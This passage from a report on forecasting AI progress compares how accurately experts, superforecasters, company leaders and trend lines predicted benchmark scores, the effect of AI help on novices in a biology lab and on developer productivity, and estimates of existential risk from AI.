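The benchmark forecasts are impressive. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, even though it required the best score to rise twentyfold after the survey opened. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where many respondents underestimated both the technology and companies' willingness to report results. They thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

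A median forecast can be accurate even when some of the individual answers are careless. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which seemed to be the highest possible average given the information supplied with the survey. Pooling the forecasts kept such answers from making the combined forecast much less accurate.

The crowd did worse on risk levels. OpenAI's 2023 preparedness framework rates the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The three median forecasts that can be scored have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average, 0.26, is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The main error was on biology and similar dangers, where many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic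 training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that threshold.

OpenAI assigns these levels itself, so forecasters also had to predict the company's conduct. It removed the persuasion category mid-year, which a forecaster who understood the models perfectly could still have failed to predict.

Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The later group was very slightly more accurate overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. A board therefore shouldn't choose its short-term forecasters by their long-term views.

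### A panel overtaken by events

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to three groups: experts, about 60 superforecasters, and more than a thousand members of the public. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of the superforecasters earned the title in the US intelligence agency's tournament, and the rest on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their track records are therefore mostly in geopolitics.

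The groups usually agreed, and their differences have so far mattered less than the error they shared. In the first three surveys, the superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. Industry professionals also forecast much like academics and policy specialists, although few of them worked at the leading AI companies, as the first section explained.

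Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than six months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest crowd had given a median of 40% for the end of 2025, which was higher than his figure for a year later. The two surveys may not have counted scores in exactly the same way, but the contrast suggests that following AI closely was more useful than seniority.

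AI matched the panel's 2030 coding forecast within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra solution adds almost seven points, so the result is weaker evidence of general progress than it first appears. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

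The third case concerns time horizons. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked for the longest task an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Year when AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability |
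|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months to go. The time horizon would have had to double only about every seven months to reach 3.4 hours in December.

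The superforecasters now expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact by about twice as much as the experts had. Their excessive caution in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to their AI forecasts today.

Counting the forecasts that AI has already overtaken exaggerates how often people underestimate its progress. A forecast that AI will reach some score in 2030 can be proved too slow at any time before then, but it can't be proved too fast until 2030. Anyone who reviews open forecasts in 2026 will therefore find the ones that were too slow first. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has the same problem, because it asked for a year and would still be open if no AI had reached gold. The AI Digest survey avoids the problem because all its questions had the same deadline,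 and its respondents erred in both directions. It is the better guide to how biased forecasters were, even though it covers only one year and one kind of respondent.

### Unsolved mathematics

The largest known forecasting errors were on problems that no human had solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven such problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Forecasters considered several versions of the question of when AI would solve one.

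| Who answered | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | Question opened October 2024 | AI, working independently, solves one and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at top conferences | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem of this kind | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

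The figures come from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), Todd, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

The AI researchers' median was about 28 years too late, even though their professional knowledge should have helped and they answered at the end of 2024, when AI systems were already improving quickly at competition mathematics. The 17 Metaculus forecasters were also too late, but they gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030 despite facing a stricter question. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, so the Metaculus question may not resolve soon. The LEAP experts' 10% would get a Brier score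 of 0.81 if their question resolves yes on the basis of this result.

Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He says he had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That theory was reasonable, but there was little evidence for or against it. If a thousand specialists all share such a theory and it is wrong, averaging their forecasts won't correct the error.

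Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did foresee the progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people have made predictions that it is easy to look back and find one who was right, and doing so doesn't help a board decide whom to believe next time.

### Were the company leaders right?

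Todd argues that company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, came closest to predicting AI progress over the previous 18 months. In his view, superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, while AI experts did somewhat better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

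A year's delay on a six-month forecast may not matter much to a regulator if longer forecasts also slip by only a year. But 18 months is three times as long as predicted, and if longer forecasts slip in the same proportion, a capability expected in three years could take nine. Todd's rule is based on short-term predictions, so it doesn't show which kind of slippage to expect.

The leaders also disagree with one another, so their forecasts have to be judged individually. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei predicted AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities in perhaps five to ten years.

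A tally of well-known predictions gives the leaders a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five of its 11 predictions by 4 September 2026 and judged only one correct, that AI would win gold at the Olympiad. Its four misses include three by company leaders:

- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
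- Musk made the prediction about surpassing any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site aims to record the loudest predictions, which probably became loud partly because they left out doubts. Its score could also change a lot as the other six predictions are resolved. If only the three listed as on track come true, the record will be four out of 11. If all six come true, it will be seven. Todd and the site can honestly reach opposite verdicts because each chose which statements to count.

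The graders also had to interpret the predictions. Amodei's "90% of code" could mean code at his own company or all code in the world. The website counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but two other graders, discussed next, judged a similar passage in their own work to be fairly accurate. That passage said that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees.

To score leaders fairly, someone would have to collect every dated prediction they made before the outcomes were known and work out what each one meant at the time. Few of the predictions include a probability, so most can't be given a Brier score. Clark's 60% for the end of 2028 is an exception.

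### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-documented forecasting record by someone with inside experience comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures group, who are outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* made dozens of concrete claims about benchmarks, money and computing power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, compares the claims about the first year with what happened.

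They measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that progress matched it and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 0.65 in February 2026, and they raised it to about 0.75 in a preliminary update in July. Todd cites a later range of 0.7 to 0.9 from the same group.

| Claim | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
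| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The figures in the last row are Todd's. The scenario was too fast on most measures but too slow on revenue, which even people who expected an exceptionally rapid takeoff underestimated.

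The forecasters graded themselves, which is a weakness, and several of their choices affected the result. They preferred to average over categories of prediction, which put progress at 0.58 to 0.66 times the forecast pace. Using individual predictions would have given a more flattering mean of 0.75 or median of 0.84. On coding time horizons, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast they had meant to publish, but the graph they actually published contained an error, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace it showed. The second figure is the relevant one for a reader who relied on the graph.

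Todd notes that the scenario showed what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which comes earlier than their median forecast because delays can be very long. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Quoting 2027 as the year they expected makes them look more confident, and perhaps more wrong, than they were.

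Actual progress was about a quarter slower than the scenario, which is still a good result for such an aggressive forecast. The LEAP experts were much further off on the coding benchmark, where AI reached their 2030 figure within weeks. But this comparison doesn't show whether Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI helped, because he wrote with colleagues and the group works mainly from published measurements that any outsider could use.

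### The missing comparison

No published study has scored AI company staff and outsiders on the same resolved questions. The arguments for and against insiders being the best AI forecasters therefore both rely on statements selected after the outcomes were known.

LEAP could provide a first test, because its 20 panellists from the five leading AI companies answer the same questions on the same dates as everyone else. Once enough questions resolve, the institute could compare their pooled forecast with those of many random groups of 20 other experts. Twenty people is a small sample, and they may feel unable to use confidential results in a published forecast, but the comparison would be much better evidence than a list of quotations.

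In Anthropic's survey, most of its staff and most of the American public disagreed about whether there would be a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The outcome will eventually show which majority was right, but it will be only one result.

### Why the forecasts missed

Many forecasters relied on years when AI had improved more slowly. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, but his compromise was sensible given what he knew. Taking the outside view means choosing which past cases to learn from, and when a field has just sped up, most past cases come from the slower period and can make forecasts too low.

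Forecasters also tended to read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Scores between 0% and 100% usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. A simple way to produce such a curve is to multiply the odds of solving a problem by a fixed amount in each period. If s is the score as a fraction, then

odds = s / (1 − s)

The example below starts at 2%, and the odds double every six months. The last column shows the forecast of someone who sees only the first step and extends it in a straight line.

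| Months | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 8% | 6% |
| 24 | 25% | 10% |
| 36 | 57% | 14% |
| 48 | 84% | 17% |

Todd made this mistake. He says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

Near the top of the curve, a straight-line forecast is too high instead. In the same example, the score rises from 40% to 57% between months 30 and 36. Extending that rise gives a forecast of 91% a year later, but the actual score will be 84%. The AI Digest crowd may have made a similar mistake on SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling, because 87% of the problems had been solved by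 at least one model.

Real scores rise less evenly than in the example. The odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath doubled about four times when OpenAI announced its o3 model, roughly once more during the rest of 2025, and then between four and five times by September 2026. An S-shaped curve is a better starting point for a forecast than a straight line, but it can't predict when the next jump will come.

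Some forecasters had old information. OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%. AI Digest did not update the figures it showed respondents until several weeks after the survey opened, and some people still reasoned from the older ones.

On the revenue question, old information accounts for roughly 40% of the gap between the median forecast of $16 billion and the actual $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times.

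Insiders have an obvious advantage here. An Anthropic employee who had seen Mythos's results in April 2026 could have beaten almost the whole LEAP panel on the time horizon question without any forecasting skill. Inside knowledge helps most with questions about the next few months and the employee's own company. It would have been much less useful in 2022 for predicting the Olympiad result three years later.

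### The trend line as a rival forecaster

Extending a trend takes almost no effort, and no group of people in the 2022 tournament beat it. The method has also worked on at least one question about AI since then. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute drew a straight line through AI systems' scores on its ForecastBench test. The line projected that AI systems would reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

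*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. That was four months before the central date and well inside the interval. "Level" here means statistically indistinguishable, which is easier to establish than true equality. Metaculus had similar results. According to Wilson, its team of AI systems was 20.03 points per question behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026, before the statistical tie that summer. Even then, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

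A second trend line gave a later date, June 2027. Metaculus drew it by extending the scores of AI systems that used only a single simple prompt. The two lines used different questions and different kinds of AI system, and either would have seemed a reasonable choice in advance.

Extrapolating a trend fails when the growth rate changes. Many AI Digest respondents who explained their revenue forecasts had assumed that revenue would continue to grow two- to threefold a year. Even from the correct starting figure, the higher rate gives $19.2 billion, just over three-fifths of the actual total. Forecasters must also decide how many years of data to include, and in early 2025 that decision separated the forecasts that were too slow from the accurate ones.

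A board can start by asking for two trend lines, one fitted to the whole record and one to the last year or two. Then it can ask both insiders and outsiders what they know that isn't reflected in those trends, such as a finished but unpublished result or a shortage of chips. If a forecaster can't name any such information, the board has little reason to prefer that forecast to the trend lines.

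## Forecasting AI's effects outside the benchmark

A board deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know what people will manage to do with it as well as how it scores on benchmarks, and the most accurate forecasters can differ between the two questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores by more than subject experts did. But when 77 people predicted how much AI would help novices in a biology laboratory, superforecasters came closest. The evidence for this reversal comes from one trial, and the experts who forecast its result were biologists and biosecurity specialists, while the 2022 panel covered several fields.

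### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

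For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. They had equipment and materials but no written procedures or teacher. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped (p = 0.759), but it isn't good evidence that AI was useless, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

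Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI giving no help or modest help, and probably rule out a fivefold gain on a typical task.

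### What the forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
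| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists' largest mistake was overestimating novices who had the internet but no AI. They expected these novices to succeed more than four times as often as they did. The superforecasters were almost right about this success rate, but they still expected AI to double it. Both groups overestimated AI's help by similar amounts, measured by the difference between each group's median forecasts with and without AI. The trial is therefore better evidence that superforecasters can judge how often novices fail than that they understand what AI adds.

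Even the ranking is uncertain. The virologists' forecasts for the AI group differed from everyone else's with p = 0.065. Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave p = 0.239 for the AI group and p = 0.727 for the group without AI. None of these differences is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasters many times and found the same order in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, but that seems too strong when it may not hold in up to a quarter of the samples.

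One stronger hint is that the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, about three of the 15 should have been virologists, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1.5%. However, the institute chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others.

The trial's designers were wrong too. To decide how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They had consulted experts and run a pilot, but the tasks were much harder for novices than they expected.

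### The same model on a written test

A few months earlier, a similar mix of people had made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about troubleshooting experiments, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

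Active Site's participants had o3 from their first day in the laboratory. The model had matched top virologists on a written test, but it made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. A board that raised its forecast for the laboratory because it had underestimated AI the first time would have made that forecast less accurate.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests make AI look better than it is because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check, so low use doesn't explain the result.

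SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of the gap between the written test and the laboratory could close without novices becoming more skilled.

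Participants in the 2025 survey also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team, and the generalists gave similar answers. AI has already matched that team, so these answers, taken literally, imply that the risk is now 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed the 77 forecasters of the Active Site trial, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, their median estimate was still 0.3%.

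Those forecasters said the risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. So a fivefold gain in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled their estimate, while a test score multiplied the other group's by five. One would expect the laboratory result to have the larger effect, since it is much closer to the harm. Differences in the groups and wording may explain some of this, but a board shouldn't treat either multiplier as a measurement.

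### Experienced developers and a 19% slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives a second comparison, this time with skilled users in software. It reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI.

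They also described the trial to outside experts and paid them for accurate forecasts.

| Who estimated | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured effect** | **19% more** |

Every group got the direction of the effect wrong. Professional knowledge of AI made almost no difference, since the machine learning experts' and economists' forecasts were one percentage point apart. The developers knew the work and came closer, but even after finishing it they thought AI had saved them time. The machine learning group included staff from frontier AI companies, whose forecasts the paper doesn't report separately. No superforecasters took part, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better here too.

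The measured slowdown has a 95% interval of 2% to 39% and applies to 16 people who knew their own code extremely well. With AI, they spent less time writing code and more time giving instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Their forecasts still contained useful information. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. Like the online workers who predicted the results of DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, they were much better at ranking outcomes than at estimating their size.

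### What METR found in 2026

AI tools improved quickly after that trial, and measuring their effect became harder. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so the interval for each group includes no change.

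Both figures are probably too low, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The estimate was 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large time saving, so their ranking of tasks again seems to have been informative.

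People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

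Because some people refused to work without AI, METR then tried giving it to everyone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, chosen at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is the gain from one model to another on a single task with a clear score, so it can't be compared directly with the results of the earlier trials.

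In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also tried to estimate AI's effect on a whole company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

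In late 2026, a board would probably underestimate AI if it still quoted the 19% slowdown, and overestimate it if it accepted the threefold speed-up at face value.

### How a capable system can have a small effect

Some tasks succeed only if every step does. Suppose a novice's project has three steps, with a 40% chance of success at each. The chance of finishing is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

If AI raises the novice's chance of success at one step to 80%, the novice finishes 12.8% of the time. If it does so at all three steps, the novice finishes 51% of the time. AI's practical effect can therefore stay small for years while AI improves at some of the steps, then grow very quickly once it helps with the rest.

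Time works in a similar way. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making half of a job three times as fast makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this kind of bottleneck in data from 718 firms. AI coding tools raised productivity, but the gains didn't fully reach the firms' output. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each other's code and asked for more revisions. In science, the bottleneck may be laboratory work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less with experiments.

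High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results on office work either. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its benchmark index.

### Why each group goes wrong

Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, which would explain why their forecasts were so far off even for novices without AI. But novices found one of the core tasks, keeping cells alive, easier than the trial's designers had assumed, so expertise doesn't always make people underestimate difficulty.

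Users may misjudge their own gains because they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the laboratory trial fits it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A failed experiment is obvious to the person who ran it, but a developer may not notice losing 20 minutes to checking AI-written code.

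Staff at AI companies know about unpublished results, but they also use their own products heavily, which makes them particularly prone to misjudging productivity gains. METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about these gains, in preference to the individual employees who use the tools.

Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before and to expect modest change. This helps when predicting experiments, because forecasters generally overestimate the effect of whatever an experiment is testing, according to research that Hong and colleagues cite. It worked for the laboratory trial, but the same caution probably contributed to their underestimates of AI in 2022, because relying on low base rates makes forecasts less accurate when change is fast.

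The trial's forecasters may now be making the second error. After they learned the results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. This forecast is reasonable if AI continues to help with only some of the steps, but it could be far too low if the better advice from 2026 models helps with all of them.

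### Which kind of question is it?

A board can tell whether a question is about capability or practical effect by asking what it would have to measure to answer it. The question is about capability if running the AI system by itself would answer it, and about practical effect if someone would have to compare people or organisations that have the system with others that don't.

| Question | Kind | Where to start |
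|---|---|---|
| Will the next model beat virologists on a written test? | Capability | The trend in scores, and people who follow AI closely |
| Will the model help novices complete laboratory work? | Effect | The success rate of novices without AI |
| How much time does the model save our engineers? | Effect | A randomised comparison |
| Will the company finish its safety research sooner? | Effect | The slowest step that AI doesn't speed up |

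Some questions mix the two. OpenAI's risk levels depend on a model's capabilities, what a novice could do with them, and the company's decisions. The AI Digest crowd forecast these levels less accurately than it forecast benchmark scores.

To learn how much AI changes an outcome, the board should ask for two forecasts, one without AI and one with it. A single forecast of 40% success would have hidden that the virologists already expected 30% without AI. Specialists can list the steps and say where beginners get stuck, and forecasters with good records can then estimate the probabilities. Users can say which tasks AI helps with most, but the board shouldn't rely on them to estimate how much it helps.

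If the question is about productivity, the board also has to define a gain. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR separates gains on the tasks people did before they had AI, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work. An engineer who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour may be ten times as fast at it, but if she would have made only one without AI, the other nine may be worth very little.

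Finally, the board should check which models the novices used in the last trial, where the base rate comes from. If those novices failed because the AI gave them bad advice, and newer models give good advice, that trial is a poor starting point for a forecast. A small new trial of the step where most people failed would be more useful than another round of forecasts.

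## Risk estimates that cannot be scored in time

A small laboratory trial can show within months how much AI helps a novice, but no similar test can show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. A board must decide about its next model long before anyone learns the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the outcome are hard to find. The 2022 tournament, which Karger and Tetlock helped to run, tried to work around these problems by paying people to persuade one another and to predict one another's answers.

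### What the two groups estimated

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. (Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The organisers recruited experts from universities, think tanks and industry, so the experts' answers are weak evidence of what AI company staff believe.

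Hadshar gives these median estimates:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median expert gave a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

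The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks, but not all. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that both groups put extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Forecasters have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from, but no such record for AI.

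The groups also largely agreed that advanced AI was coming. The experts' median date for it was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about its consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

All these numbers may depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them. Several hundred members of the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them the probabilities of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number shown, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples, several chose the new lowest. Karger said nobody had yet tried this on experts or superforecasters.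 They are probably less easily swayed, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

Estimates from company staff are even harder to compare. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. His estimate has no date and could include outcomes in which nobody dies, so it can't be compared with the experts' 12% or 3%.

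### Four months of paid argument

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

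Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Dropouts may explain part of this modest convergence, because 51% of the experts left, compared with only 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would fall without anybody changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their estimates much, but nobody can check this.

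Some of the arguments stalled at the start over what counted as evidence. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Karger thought some of the discussions were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

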